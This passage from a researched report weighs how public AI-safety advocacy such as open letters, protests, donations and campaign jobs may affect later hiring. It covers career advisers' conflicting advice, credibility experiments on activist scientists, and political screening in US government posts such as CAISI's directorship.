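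Segerie calls making one's views public "an investment" and wants people to publish predictions about AI so that they get credit for having been right early. He also regrets that nobody keeps a citation count for changing a minister's mind. But he accepts part of the case for a low profile. Officials invite CeSIA into technical and diplomatic meetings partly because they see it as a serious organisation, and he says that purely advocacy organisations hit a glass ceiling in international institutions. He argues that a mature field needs both insiders and outsiders, and that speaking frankly has become much less risky since Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models drew attention to AI's dangers. That division of labour may be sensible for the field, but it does little to help an outsider who later wants an insider's job.

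Advocacy jobs can also end abruptly for reasons unrelated to reputation. Green-Lowe wrote in 2025 that most of AI safety's institutional donors had refused to fund CAIP and that its staff would very likely have to find jobs in other fields. The graduate student would learn more about the career claim from how those ten staff members fared than from the ratio of researchers to advocates.

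## The case that it depends on the job, and where career advisers contradict each other

Supporters of a low profile and supporters of speaking openly both make general claims about how people react to advocates. A third view is that no such claim will hold, because employers want different things. One employer may treat a record of advocacy as a credential and another may treat it as a liability, so on this view an advocate should work backwards from the job she wants.

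For example, 80,000 Hours' career guide *AI policy in the US government* recommends election campaign work as a route to a congressional job if the candidate wins. It also warns that an association with one party, including a donation, effectively ties people to that party for many jobs and may keep them out of political appointments while the other party holds the White House. The two pieces of advice are compatible. Congressional jobs are almost always partisan, so applicants have to belong to one side, and six months of campaigning is good evidence that they do. The same six months would probably count against them if the other party held the White House and were choosing a director for CAISI.

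Public writing can also change in value over a career. In *A career in technology policy*, Parsons (2026) describes a blog he has run for almost 20 years, in which he assessed technologies and legislation. Through it he learned to write for varied audiences and met a range of his professional contacts. The blog has gone quiet since he joined the office of Ontario's privacy commissioner. Public writing that helps someone become known can become awkward after they join a regulator, because they may have to deal officially with the technologies they used to criticise.

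### What 80,000 Hours tells would-be advocates

In its review of AI safety advocacy careers, as it stood in September 2026, 80,000 Hours gives different advice for different kinds of advocacy. It tells people to show their skills by building a track record of getting attention for AI safety, through a thoughtful presence on X, articles on Substack or coverage in even a small news outlet. It advises people who want to work on legislation to show detailed knowledge of AI news, keep a professional tone and expect employers to scrutinise their social media if they apply to government or Congress. It advises people drawn to grassroots campaigns, or to holding companies accountable, to try instead to reach a wide audience and bring attention to AI risk directly.

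This advice is consistent for a reader who has already chosen between legislation and grassroots campaigning, but the graduate student hasn't. If she spends two years trying to reach as many people as possible and then applies to a Senate committee, its staff will read posts she wrote for a different audience. The review doesn't explain what they will look for. A professional tone may not be enough, since the staff may object to the position itself, such as a call to ban superintelligence.

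Matt Beard, an adviser at 80,000 Hours writing in a personal capacity, is less worried about publishing. In *Your goal isn't really to get a job*, Beard (2025) sums up his career advice as "get good, be known". He thinks people tend to be too cautious about their online reputation, especially early on, and that many hiring managers would rather read a thoughtful blog post than judge a candidate by a CV alone. A reader objected that people expect policy staff to be seen and not heard. Beard agreed that anyone who wants to be a staffer or work in a think tank should be careful online, and should first earn trust by doing good work on whatever agenda they are given. But he thought being known still mattered in policy, even if only to a small group who could vouch for them.

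A candidate can have an excellent reputation in Washington and almost no public record. One expert 80,000 Hours consulted would rather see an aspiring policy worker meet 50 people there than write 50 pages.

Another reader of *Your goal isn't really to get a job* explained how a public record can help an applicant even if she doesn't outshine a rival. Employers find it hard to tell whether someone is excellent, and they may leave a job unfilled if they aren't confident about anyone. Public work gives them something to check. This is a good argument for publishing an essay or a piece of code, but it hardly applies to signing a letter, which shows what someone believes but not how well she reasons.

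### Which job to take first

80,000 Hours distinguishes "insider" strategies, which influence policy from within established institutions, from "outsider" strategies, which try to shift the political environment. An insider might negotiate the wording of a bill, while an outsider might try to make voters care whether it passes. Most movements use both, but Leicht fears outsiders can damage insiders' standing.

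The distinction is about methods, so people with the same employer can fall on different sides of it. A lobbyist at a campaign group may spend her days with committee staff, who can vouch for her if she later applies to work in Congress. A colleague who organises demonstrations has the same group's name on her CV, but her record is more public and she probably knows fewer officials.

80,000 Hours says that for someone who hopes to do both kinds of work, getting government experience first can keep more options open, because people typically find it easier to move from government into advocacy than the reverse. It also considers a staff job in the executive branch, Congress or a state official's office the most valuable preparation for advocacy, ahead of public relations or communications work. Advocacy groups often want people who have been on the government side of a meeting about a bill.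 On this advice, the graduate student should apply to a congressional office before she accepts the campaign group's offer, even if she eventually wants to campaign.

The claim that moving from government to advocacy is easier than the reverse comes without data. It is plausible, but it could be true even if an advocacy record did no harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that advocacy groups hire 40 of every 100 former government staff who apply, while government hires only 10 of every 100 advocates who apply. Applicants moving from government to advocacy then succeed four times as often. But if government also hires only 10 of every 100 equally qualified university researchers, the advocates are at no disadvantage, because government is hard for both groups to get into. *The US AI policy landscape*, which 80,000 Hours also publishes, gives some reason to expect that government is hard to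 get into in general. It describes federal agency hiring as slow and opaque, with idiosyncratic criteria and waits of months for a reply.

The case for starting in government also depends on having time for a second job. *The US AI policy landscape* generally recommends building skills and contacts early, even in jobs that have little to do with AI, and using them later. But it advises people who expect the most important decisions within three to five years to focus on AI earlier, for instance in congressional staff jobs, which often require only a bachelor's degree and can lead to quick promotion. If the decisions come even sooner, the student's first job may be the only one that matters, in which case it makes no difference how easily she could have moved to another.

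Her views might also change while she is inside. 80,000 Hours wrote in 2023 career advice that people with strong connections to AI companies may find it difficult to conclude that AI development should slow down, or to argue for it. Officials who depend on those companies' cooperation might face similar pressure. If she absorbs her institution's views, she may no longer want to campaign once she is free to do so.

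### Advice on five choices

The sharpest contrast with 80,000 Hours comes from PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in developing the most powerful AI. PauseAI's *Take action* encourages people to protest, sign petitions and post about AI risk. It tells them to be bold and, by default, to save caveats for footnotes or for when somebody asks. PauseAI also says that people just starting in alignment, the technical work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, should consider switching to campaigning for a pause unless they are extremely skilled or have had a significant new insight. It thinks that without a pause these newcomers won't have time to become useful researchers.

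Successif helps professionals move into work on AI risk. Its *Join our AI program* offers safety researchers and policy analysts a course in media advocacy that covers interviews, hostile conversations and op-eds.

Two posts on the Effective Altruism Forum give advice about protest. In *Protesting Now for AI Regulation might be more Impactful than AI Governance*, Nick (2025) addresses people who have spent months or years failing to get a job in AI governance. Nick argues that they are competing with hundreds of skilled people to write papers that might at best lead to minor amendments, while there is almost no AI activism.

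*You should come to the AI protest* urged people to join a lawful march past the San Francisco offices of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in July 2026, even if they worked for one of those companies. The writer doesn't think it realistic that a background check would reveal someone's attendance and lead an employer to reject them. The post makes a possible exception for people with strong evidence that their impact depends on one particular job and that the employer would actually reject them. The writer acknowledges that marchers might be photographed or face consequences at work, but notes that California law gives employees some protection. The post also suggests bringing colleagues, because if ten employees march, the story is about employees in general rather than one person.

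The table lists what these advisers recommend, along with advice from earlier in the report. An empty cell means the adviser gives no specific advice on that choice.

| Adviser | Sign an open letter | Post under one's own name | Donate to a party | Work at a campaign group | Join a lawful protest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours | | Yes, in a professional tone for legislative work | Expect it to tie you to that party for many jobs | Yes, if it suits you, but government first keeps more options open | |
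| Beard | | Yes, but carefully if you want to be a staffer or work in a think tank | | | |
| Horizon Institute | | One or two good pieces, especially for think tanks | | | |
| *Considerations around career costs of political donations* | | Easily found attacks on Trump count against you in a Republican administration | Usually not, if you want a policy career and might serve Republicans | A strongly AI-safety-affiliated employer counts against you in a Republican administration | |
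| Filan | | | Think twice about giving less than $100 | | |
| Successif | | Offers training in op-eds and interviews | | | |
| PauseAI | Yes | Yes, boldly | | Consider it if you are new to alignment | Yes |
| Nick | | | | | Yes, especially if you can't get a governance job |
| *You should come to the AI protest* | | | | | Yes, unless a particular job is at stake |

None of them tells people not to post under their own names, but they disagree about tone. A post that puts all its caveats in a footnote may please PauseAI but worry a congressional office. Everyone in the table would probably accept a careful analysis of a bill, although PauseAI might find it timid.

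The graduate student gets much less help with the letter her friend wants her to sign. Of these advisers, only PauseAI makes a specific recommendation about signing, and it is recruiting for a cause. The advice on protest also comes entirely from people who want more protesters. The career discussion in *You should come to the AI protest* is about jobs at AI companies, so it offers little guidance on how a Senate office or CAISI would react to a photograph of her at the march.

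### Why the advisers differ

Some of the disagreement arises because the advisers have different people in mind. Beard adapted his post from a talk to students, who have little else to show an employer. Successif's advisers had held more than 400 sessions with over 200 mid-career and senior professionals, according to its *Challenges from career transitions*. An experienced engineer who writes an op-ed already has a reputation, so readers can judge her by more than the op-ed. Nick's readers have been turned down so often that they may feel they have few prospects left to protect.

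The advisers also have different jobs in mind. 80,000 Hours generally doesn't recommend a low-level civil service job as a first step towards influencing AI policy, because reaching a senior position usually takes a long time. Many of its readers will therefore apply to Congress or a think tank, where politics and public writing matter more. *Considerations around career costs of political donations* was written mainly for technical people, for whom donations seem to matter less. A student who wants to test models at CAISI could be more careful than she needs to be if she follows advice meant for congressional staffers.

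Advice also depends on how much time the adviser thinks is left. If governments will take 20 years to settle how to control AI, three years spent building a reputation is a small part of that time. PauseAI thinks there is far less time, and suggests that all other work may be like rearranging the deckchairs on the Titanic. An adviser who agrees will not worry much about how advocacy might affect a job application in 2036.

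Advice can also become outdated. In 2023, 80,000 Hours knew of few openings in advocacy and told people to study AI deeply before speaking about it in public. By 2026, it reported that advocacy groups were growing and sometimes struggled to find great candidates. It also cited a survey in which AI safety leaders named advocacy as the most under-resourced part of the field relative to its importance.

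80,000 Hours, like the campaigners, wants to reduce the danger from AI. But it expects people to do so largely through their jobs, so it counts a lost job as a loss to the cause as well as to the person. PauseAI and Soares put more weight on what people say in public now. *You should come to the AI protest* openly asks readers to accept some personal risk for a shared cause.

Organisations also have an interest in the advice they give. PauseAI needs volunteers and invites people to give anything from five minutes to five days a week. Its *FAQ* lists 17 questions, including who pays for the group and whether a pause could backfire, but none about how joining might affect a member's career. 80,000 Hours runs a job board. BlueDot Impact, which offers courses on AI safety, describes its purpose in *Inside Successif*, its announcement of a careers event, as "building the workforce needed to safely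 navigate AGI", meaning AI roughly as capable as people across most kinds of work. Organisations that help people find jobs have more reason than a protest group to think about failed applications, but they may overlook the value of a march that leads to no job.

Even a disinterested adviser may not know what gets people hired. In *Career Advice*, a guide to careers in responsible AI, Keeling tells readers to treat his own advice with caution. He argues that a carpenter who has made countless chairs is the right person to ask about making one, but most people rarely land a dream job, so they understand the causes poorly and greatly underrate luck. By that standard, the best people to ask about an advocacy record are hiring managers and vetting officers who have judged hundreds of applicants. 80,000 Hours consulted many experts for its review of advocacy careers, but they preferred to remain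 anonymous, so readers can't tell how many have hired anyone.

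## What experiments show about advocacy and credibility

People who advise a low profile expect a record of campaigning to lower others' opinion of the campaigner, whereas Soares expects frankness to raise it. Several research teams have tested similar predictions. They write short descriptions of a scientist, called vignettes, that differ mainly in how much she campaigns. They randomize which version each reader sees, or the order of the versions, and ask readers to rate her. If the ratings differ by more than luck would explain, the descriptions must have caused the difference. The ratings measure *credibility*, which is how competent, honest and impartial an audience thinks a person is. The raters are mostly ordinary Americans. The scientists in the vignettes mostly work on the climate, and none of them campaigns about AI.

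When asked about advocacy by scientists in general, more people approve than disapprove. Cologna and colleagues surveyed 71,922 people in 68 countries, and *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists' activism* (Thürmer, Braid and colleagues, 2026) reports that 54 per cent of them supported such advocacy and 20 per cent disagreed. In another survey, in the United States, 51 per cent thought scientists should take an active role in policy debates, but the figure was 67 per cent among Democrats and 35 per cent among Republicans. Experiments are more useful here than surveys because a person can believe that scientists have every right to campaign and still discount what a campaigner tells her.

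### Statements and proposals

In the summer of 2014, John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University recruited more than 1,200 American adults. Participants read a biography of Dr Dave Wilson, a fictional climate scientist, and a single Facebook post by him, as one of the team explains in The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust*. Eos' *Scientist Credibility Unhurt by Climate Advocacy, Study Suggests* describes six versions of the post, each with a different level of advocacy. Five of the six harmed neither Wilson's credibility nor that of his colleagues, according to ScienceBlog's *Public may be more accepting of advocacy by climate scientists*. *Politicized Scientists* (Alabrese, Capozza and Garg, 2024) identifies the exception as support for nuclear power.

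This is the best-known evidence that scientists can advocate safely, but it is limited. If the six groups were about equal, each had roughly 200 people, so the study could have missed a small loss of credibility. Participants also saw only one post by a stranger, while a vetting officer may read ten years of a candidate's posts. *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017) reports that Simon Donner, a scientist at the University of British Columbia, welcomed the findings in a commentary but warned colleagues not to take them as a "green light" to say anything without thinking about the repercussions.

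The nuclear result suggests that what a scientist proposes matters more than whether she proposes anything. Beall, Myers and colleagues tested this in *Controversy matters* (2017) with 2,453 American adults and four topics: flu, marijuana, severe weather and climate change. The scientist gave only information, information plus a solution few people would dispute, or information plus a controversial solution. In the climate version, according to Thürmer and colleagues, the less disputed solution was education campaigns and the controversial one was regulation and mandates.

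Beall, Myers and colleagues' *Correction* (2019) gives new figures, published after the team found errors in its data. Compared with giving information alone, proposing a controversial solution lowered the scientist's credibility by 0.38 when the subject was flu and raised it by 0.26 when the subject was severe weather. The changes for marijuana (−0.17) and climate change (−0.01) were small enough to be chance. A mild proposal about flu raised her credibility by 0.22.

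Beall and colleagues think the motives participants saw in the scientist explain the result. Participants who thought she wanted to serve the public rated her differently from those who thought she wanted to persuade it, and her proposal affected which motives they saw. This explanation is plausible but less certain than the main result, because the researchers randomly assigned the proposals but not participants' beliefs about her motives. People who already distrusted scientists may have been more likely to suspect bad motives.

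### Marches and arrests

Someone who protests appears less neutral than someone who writes a post. Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron (2025) studied this effect in *Out of the labs and into the streets*, a registered report, which means that a journal reviewed the hypotheses and methods before anyone collected the data. In October 2024 they gave 2,856 Americans a news article about a protest against offshore oil drilling. The article described either a lawful march or civil disobedience that ended in arrests. In one version only ordinary citizens protested. In another, Dr Alex Fraser, an environmental scientist, endorsed the protest without joining it, and in a third he took part.

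Participants trusted Fraser about as much when he joined the protest as when he only endorsed it. Their trust in environmental scientists in general was the same in all three versions. Republicans trusted scientists less to begin with, but Fraser's involvement didn't widen the gap.

The evidence for these two findings differs greatly in strength. The researchers used Bayes factors, which measure how many times better one hypothesis predicts the data than another. For trust in environmental scientists generally, the hypothesis of no effect predicted the data 38 times better than the alternative. For trust in Fraser himself, which is what matters to a job applicant, it predicted the data only 1.85 times better, which is very weak evidence. If anything, the ratings leaned in favour of taking part. Only 29 per cent of the people who read about Fraser mentioned a scientist's support for the protest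 when they summarised the article, so many may hardly have noticed him.

The design also omits the comparison that the graduate student needs, because every participant who rated Fraser knew that he supported the protest. The experiment can therefore show that marching damages a scientist's credibility no more than endorsing a march does, but both might damage it a good deal compared with doing neither.

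Thürmer and colleagues made that comparison in two experiments. In the first, 491 Americans each read statements by two environmental scientists. One belonged to activist groups, attended rallies and wrote to politicians, while the other talked to newspapers and wrote for the public. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the activist's competence at 5.44 and the other scientist's at 5.65. The gap was small, at 0.15 standard deviations (*d* = 0.15), where the standard deviation measures how widely individual answers spread. Participants also thought the activist slightly more hypocritical, but no less moral or friendly, and they agreed with her statement about as much.

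Even this small effect may overstate how much credibility a scientist would lose by attending rallies if she kept her politics out of her papers. The activist also told readers that her research was closely aligned with her politics and that she saw no strong divide between her research and her activism, while her colleague claimed to speak "as a neutral expert".

The second experiment, with 636 Americans, found much worse results for activists. This time the activist organised street protests and had recently been arrested for trying to block trains, while the other scientist taught, did research and organised lectures. Participants rated the activist's expertise 0.63 standard deviations lower and the credibility of her findings 0.54 lower. Trust in her findings averaged 6.71 out of 10, compared with 8.15 for the other scientist, a drop of about 18 per cent. Trust in her whole field was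 also a quarter of a standard deviation lower, which gives some support to Leicht's fear that campaigners damage the standing of experts who never joined them.

The arrest probably explains much of the difference between the two experiments, but perhaps not all of it, because the comparison also changed, from a scientist who gave television interviews to a lecturer who stayed out of public life.

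The choice of comparison also helps explain why an earlier experiment by Friedman found no loss of credibility among college students. Thürmer and colleagues took their description of the arrested scientist from that experiment, and the two groups rated him or her similarly, at 6.11 in Friedman's experiment and 6.71 in the new one. According to Thürmer and colleagues, Friedman's experiment did not include a scientist who did no activism. In the new experiment, that scientist scored 8.15. Friedman's students also leaned left and strongly supported environmental action.

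In Dablander and colleagues' experiment, Fraser's involvement didn't turn participants against drilling, win the activists more support or increase donations to environmental groups. The experiment involved only one scientist in one news article, so it is a limited test of a movement's influence. Still, the result is consistent with the argument for keeping a low profile because a single person's public gesture often achieves little.

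### Displays of party loyalty

Alabrese and colleagues studied what happens when scientists reveal their politics on Twitter, now X. They found that 44 per cent of nearly 98,000 American academics on the site had taken a side on at least one of five contested issues, such as abortion or immigration, between 2016 and 2022, compared with 7 per cent of ordinary American users. They then asked 1,704 Americans to rate fictional scientists whose profiles included a Twitter biography and a real tweet, and repeated the experiment with another 2,000 people.

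Participants found politically neutral scientists the most credible. They rated scientists who were moderate Democrats 7 per cent less credible than neutral ones, moderate Republicans 9 per cent less, strong Democrats 11 per cent less, and strong Republicans 39 per cent less.

These averages combine audiences that responded very differently. Participants who leaned Democratic rated strongly Republican scientists 60 per cent less credible than neutral ones. Participants who leaned Republican rated strongly Democratic scientists 26 per cent less credible than neutral ones and strongly Republican scientists 12 per cent less credible, but rated moderately Republican scientists 3 per cent more credible. Scientists who display a party affiliation therefore gain at most a little credibility with their own side and lose much more with the other.

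Some of the 39 per cent drop in credibility may reflect the claim in the strong Republican's tweet, and not just his party. An experiment with 135 journalists in several countries avoided this problem by showing them only the biographies. They still rated the strong Republican 33 per cent less credible. But 62 per cent of them were liberals, so this can't show that Republicans lose more credibility in general.

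In *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, Zhang (2023) told half of 4,260 Americans that the journal *Nature* had endorsed Joe Biden in 2020. The other half read about the journal's new visual design. Reading about the endorsement lowered Trump supporters' trust that *Nature* was well informed by 0.85 standard deviations and their trust that it was unbiased by 0.63. It raised Biden supporters' trust by 0.11 on the first measure and by a negligible amount on the second. It didn't noticeably change participants' opinions of either candidate.

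Zhang also measured behaviour by letting participants request articles, from *Nature* or other sources, on how well vaccines worked against new Covid variants. Among Trump supporters, 37 per cent of those who hadn't heard about the endorsement chose *Nature*. Hearing about it cut that share by 14 percentage points, even though the information might have affected their own health. Their trust in American scientists generally also fell, though by much less (0.13 and 0.16 standard deviations). These results may not apply to job applicants, because Zhang studied a famous journal. He also measured reactions only once, so he couldn't tell whether they lasted.

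The experiment closest to a job interview is in *Public perception of scientists* (Sonmez, Makarovs and Allum, 2023). In this conjoint experiment, 1,005 American adults saw five pairs of invented candidates for scientific adviser to local government and picked one from each pair. One pair might include a female physicist at a university who was an Independent and a male economist in government who was a Republican. A computer assigned sex, ethnicity, field, workplace and party at random, so the other features average out over some 10,000 profiles, and the researchers could compare how often people chose Independents with how often they chose Democrats or Republicans.

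Overall, participants preferred Independents to partisans. Democrats liked Democratic and Independent candidates about equally, whereas Republicans favoured only Republicans. The half of participants who weren't shown the candidates' parties gave more weight to a scientist's field and workplace than those who were.

### Where the line falls

The results in the table show why it is too simple to say that revealing a party preference damages credibility but campaigning for a cause does not, though the experiments together seem to support that rule. Some of the table's percentages are rough figures calculated from the published averages.

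| Experiment | Comparison | Effect on credibility |
|---|---|---|
| Kotcher and colleagues | Six advocacy posts by a climate scientist | No harm from five; a loss for supporting nuclear power |
| Beall and colleagues | Controversial proposal against information only | Down for flu, up for severe weather, no clear change for marijuana or climate |
| Dablander and colleagues | Joining a protest against endorsing it | No clear change |
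| Thürmer and colleagues, first experiment | Rallies and lobbying against public science communication | Competence down about 4% |
| Thürmer and colleagues, second experiment | Protest and arrest against teaching and research | Trust in findings down about 18% |
| Alabrese and colleagues | Party display against neutrality | Down 7–9% if moderate, 11% for strong Democrats, 39% for strong Republicans |
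| Zhang | Endorsing Biden against a redesign | Large fall among Trump supporters, slight rise among Biden supporters |
| Sonmez and colleagues | Partisan against Independent adviser | People chose partisans less often |

Party display doesn't explain all of the harm. If it did, scientists could safely support nuclear power, propose something controversial about flu or get arrested, as long as they named no party. The arrested scientist named none, yet her findings lost more credibility than strong Democrats did in Alabrese and colleagues' experiment. The two teams worded their questions differently, so the exact ranking means little, but the arrest clearly did some harm.

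A rule based on controversy also explains only some of the results. It would explain those for nuclear power and flu, but not why a controversial proposal about severe weather helped the scientist, or why a moderate display of party affiliation hurt her credibility.

Donner suggests a third possibility, which Zhang uses to explain his own results. Donner places advocacy on a continuum from describing facts, through recommending policies, to urging political tactics such as protesting, and expects the risk to a scientist's reputation to grow along it. Endorsing a candidate and blocking a train both belong near the political end, and both hurt credibility, while most of Kotcher's policy statements did not. But the continuum can't explain why the same kind of proposal hurt a scientist who talked about flu and helped one who talked about storms.

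Alabrese and colleagues came closest to separating the effect of the issue from the effect of the party. In a second task, they showed each participant one economist, who had tweeted about either abstract theory or research showing that certain policies harm migrants' health. Some of the economists who tweeted about migrants also had a politically slanted biography, with the label "advocate for equality" or "proud patriot". Republicans found economists who tweeted about the migrant research 12 per cent less credible than those who tweeted about theory, even when the biography had no slant. The left-leaning label lowered credibility by another 5 per cent, while the right-leaning one raised it by 5 per cent. Among Democrats, tweeting about the migrant research raised credibility by 8.6 per cent.

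Among Republicans, then, the subject damaged credibility more than the label did. Migrants' health is a partisan issue, so an economist who raises it seems to be taking a side. The useful distinction may therefore be whether the audience hears a scientist's statement as partisan, whatever she intends. This doesn't fully explain the damage from arrests and from the flu proposal, which may also reflect the doubts about motives that Beall and colleagues describe.

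Vraga and colleagues (2018), in *Scientific risk communication about controversial issues influences public perceptions*, predicted that a scientist who only described the risks of marijuana would look conservative, and that one who only described the risks of climate change would look liberal. According to Dablander and colleagues' summary of the results, describing risks affected credibility for marijuana but not for climate change.

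We can only guess how AI risk would fare in such an experiment. The superintelligence statement drew signers from both parties, but its demand for a ban is controversial, and the flu and severe weather results show that controversy doesn't always affect credibility in the same way. The larger danger for the student is that one party could adopt AI regulation as its cause after she signs and the other could oppose it. Her 2026 signature could then look partisan in 2036, even though she didn't intend it that way.

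A political donation shows only a party preference, so the experiments support Filan's warning about $3 gifts better than they support a general warning against signing letters. But none of the experiments tested donations, and giving a few dollars may suggest only a weak attachment to the party.

### From survey answers to hiring decisions

Members of the public lose nothing by rating an imaginary scientist generously, but a hiring manager has to work with the person she picks and is responsible for the choice.

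The 135 journalists in Alabrese and colleagues' study are the closest to real gatekeepers in these experiments, since many journalists choose whose opinions to print. The researchers asked how willing they were to feature an article by each scientist in a newsletter, and offered them a bonus if their top choice proved popular with readers. The journalists were 40 per cent less willing to feature a strong Republican than a neutral scientist, but only 2 per cent less willing to feature a strong Democrat, and the second difference could easily be chance. As among the public, the journalists' own politics mattered most. Liberal journalists rated Republicans 42 to 56 per cent lower, and conservative journalists rated Democrats 18 to 28 per cent lower.

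Averages across a whole population are therefore a poor guide to how the particular person reading a candidate's record will react. Thürmer and colleagues found a similar split over the arrested scientist. Participants who didn't consider themselves activists rated her findings 23 per cent less credible than the other scientist's, while those who did rated them only 9 per cent less credible. A manager who has marched herself would probably judge a candidate's activism less harshly, but might still count it against her.

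Average effects that psychologists call small can still matter when few applicants succeed. Suppose a randomly chosen member of the public decides whether to hire the student, and one in five would rate her highly enough if she had never campaigned. If the ratings follow a bell curve, the 0.15 fall in competence that Thürmer and colleagues found in their first experiment would cut her chance from 20 to about 16 per cent. The 0.63 fall in expertise after an arrest would cut it to about 7 per cent. Even the smaller of these drops, about 4 percentage points, is larger than the 0.7-point drop that was enough to make signing a letter a mistake in the earlier invented example.

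The effect in real hiring may well be weaker, because an employer also has a CV, references, writing samples and an interview, and advocacy may be only a small part of what they show. Sonmez and colleagues found that party mattered less when participants judged candidates' qualifications than when they chose between candidates. That is encouraging for someone applying to test models at CAISI, where technical skill should matter most. But the same result suggests that people may accept that a partisan is well qualified and still choose someone else.

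Information also does the most damage when it comes as a surprise. In Zhang's experiment, the Trump supporters who had least expected *Nature* to endorse anyone lost two to three times as much trust as those who were already sure it had. A manager who assumes that everyone in AI safety has signed something will learn little from one more signature, but a donation or an arrest might change her mind about the candidate. For the same reason, the student might do better to mention an awkward item herself than to let a vetting officer find it, although Zhang didn't test that.

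Zhang leaves open whether reactions fade with time, but this may matter less for careers than for public opinion. An employer drawing up a shortlist can find a ten-year-old article through a search engine, and her reaction will then be a first impression much like those in the experiments. She might still forgive a 34-year-old candidate for something written at 24, but none of the vignettes varied how long ago the advocacy took place.

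Better evidence would come directly from employers, as in résumé experiments, where researchers send out applications that are identical except for one line, such as membership of a party's student club, and count the replies. Alabrese and colleagues cite Gift and Gift (2015) and Acquisti and Fong (2020) as evidence that personal information online, including political cues, can influence how people fare in the job market. But they also cite Qiu and colleagues (2024), who found that being active on Twitter gave candidates for academic jobs an advantage in recruitment. Academics who post about their research aren't necessarily advocates, but the finding fits Beard's advice to be known.

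Scientists seem to overestimate how much public trust they would lose by expressing political views. Alabrese and colleagues told 128 scientists that the public gave politically silent scientists 7.2 out of 10 for trust, and offered a small payment for correctly guessing the score of those who spoke out. On average they predicted a 30 per cent loss, but the measured loss was 16.6 per cent. Many reported hesitating to share political views on social media, especially on subjects outside their field. If people who worry about AI misjudge the risk in the same way, some are staying quiet, or not applying for jobs, because they expect a penalty nearly twice as large as the real one.

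A résumé experiment on AI advocacy would be fairly simple to design for think tanks or technology companies. Half the applications would list a year at a campaign group, and the other half a year of similar work at an organisation that takes no public position. The method would work badly for the most political jobs. CAISI, for example, has one director at a time, and a few officials fill the post once every year or two, so even a large number of invented applications could not produce a meaningful success rate.

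## Partisanship and political screening in government hiring

Few people ever hold a post such as the CAISI directorship, so the best evidence about it comes from reported personnel cases. Those cases also help explain why a record that counts in a candidate's favor under one president can count against her under the next.

How much political screening the graduate student would face depends largely on who could dismiss her. A president can remove most political appointees at any time, so the White House checks their loyalties before hiring them and can keep checking afterwards. Sean Cairncross's long service as a Republican National Committee official probably helped him become Trump's national cyber director, but it didn't keep him in the job. Senators questioned his lack of cybersecurity experience but confirmed him anyway, according to *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After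 Tech Outages*, a Wall Street Journal story in Hindustan Times. In November 2026 the White House replaced him with a former corporate cybersecurity executive. A person familiar with the change said Trump supported firing him because he lacked the credentials for the job.

Members of Congress can also hire and fire their staff more or less as they like, but there are 535 of them, and an applicant needs only one to say yes. Officials in the same party can want different things. A letter on Republican Senator Ted Budd's website, *CAISI Letter* (Office of Senator Budd, 2026), praises CAISI's experts as a trusted resource for American AI companies and cites a newspaper report that the White House was reining CAISI in. Someone who had tested models at CAISI might therefore impress a Republican senator even if a Republican White House had doubts about her.

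Career civil servants have legal protections that the other two groups lack, but they can still lose their jobs when the administration changes. Political Wire's *Trump Pushes Out AI Experts Hired by Biden* (April 2025) relayed a report on specialists who had used AI to cut Social Security waiting times, simplify tax filing and help veterans track their medical care. The new administration quickly pushed most of them out, even though its agencies were looking for people with the same experience. Their work had little to do with AI risk, so staying quiet about the subject probably would not have saved their jobs.

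### The removal of Collin Burns

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run CAISI. Within days it replaced him with Chris Fall, who directed the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term.

Accounts differ on whether Burns had started the job. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, wrote for the Daily Signal, a conservative news site, that Burns was still going through onboarding when the department picked Fall. According to a note under the story, an earlier version described Burns as leaving CAISI. The Next Web's *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (2026) and Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* both say the administration pushed him out after four days. Both accounts could be roughly right, since new officials often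 start work before they finish the paperwork.

The reason for Burns's departure is also uncertain. MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI* relays the Washington Post's report that officials asked him to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. The Commerce Department has never publicly given that reason. One of its officials told the Daily Signal that the department had decided to move in a different direction. Later articles repeat the Anthropic explanation, but they may all be relying on the Post.

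This explanation is believable because the administration was quarreling with the company. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon responded by calling the company a "supply chain risk". According to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026), the government usually reserves this label for foreign adversaries. The White House had also considered an executive order to remove the company's products.

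If the Post is right, Burns lost the job through guilt by association. None of these reports mentions a letter he signed, an article he wrote or a protest he joined, so the case can't show that the White House punishes people for warning about AI. It does show that the White House can reject someone Commerce has already chosen. Burns's LinkedIn profile listed him as a member of Anthropic's technical staff from December 2024, so the people who chose him at Commerce presumably knew he had worked there and didn't mind.

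Association is hard to separate from advocacy here, though, because Anthropic is itself an advocate. In June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory testing of models by outside experts (Hendrix, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos Recall and the White House's Missing AI Safety Playbook*). An official who dislikes that message may hold it against an Anthropic engineer who has never spoken publicly. The student should probably expect to answer for an employer's public positions, whether or not she shares them.

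There was also a reasonable objection to Burns unrelated to party. CAISI tests Anthropic's models, so he would have been judging the work of recent colleagues. Britain had a similar argument a few months later about Matt Clifford, who designed the country's AI strategy and chaired its Advanced Research and Invention Agency. According to Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026), he resigned after taking a job at Anthropic because an MP had raised a possible conflict of interest. Nobody has reported that a conflict of interest was the White House's concern about Burns, but it could have led to the same result.

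Officials outside AI have also lost posts within days. Gary Shapley, a criminal investigator at the Internal Revenue Service, became a conservative hero in 2023 when he accused prosecutors of dragging out an investigation into Hunter Biden's taxes. In April 2025 Trump made him acting head of the agency. Three days later, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Trump planned to replace him after Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained. Shapley lasted no longer than Burns, even though his public record strongly favored him with Trump.

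Fall, who had no obvious political problem, resigned after about three months. The Commerce Department gave no reason, though an official told reporters that the appointment was "always intended to be temporary". Straight Arrow News counted him as the third head of the testing unit to leave in about a year. With that much turnover, it's hard to say how much longer Burns would have lasted if he had never worked at Anthropic.

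### How fast a connection changes in value

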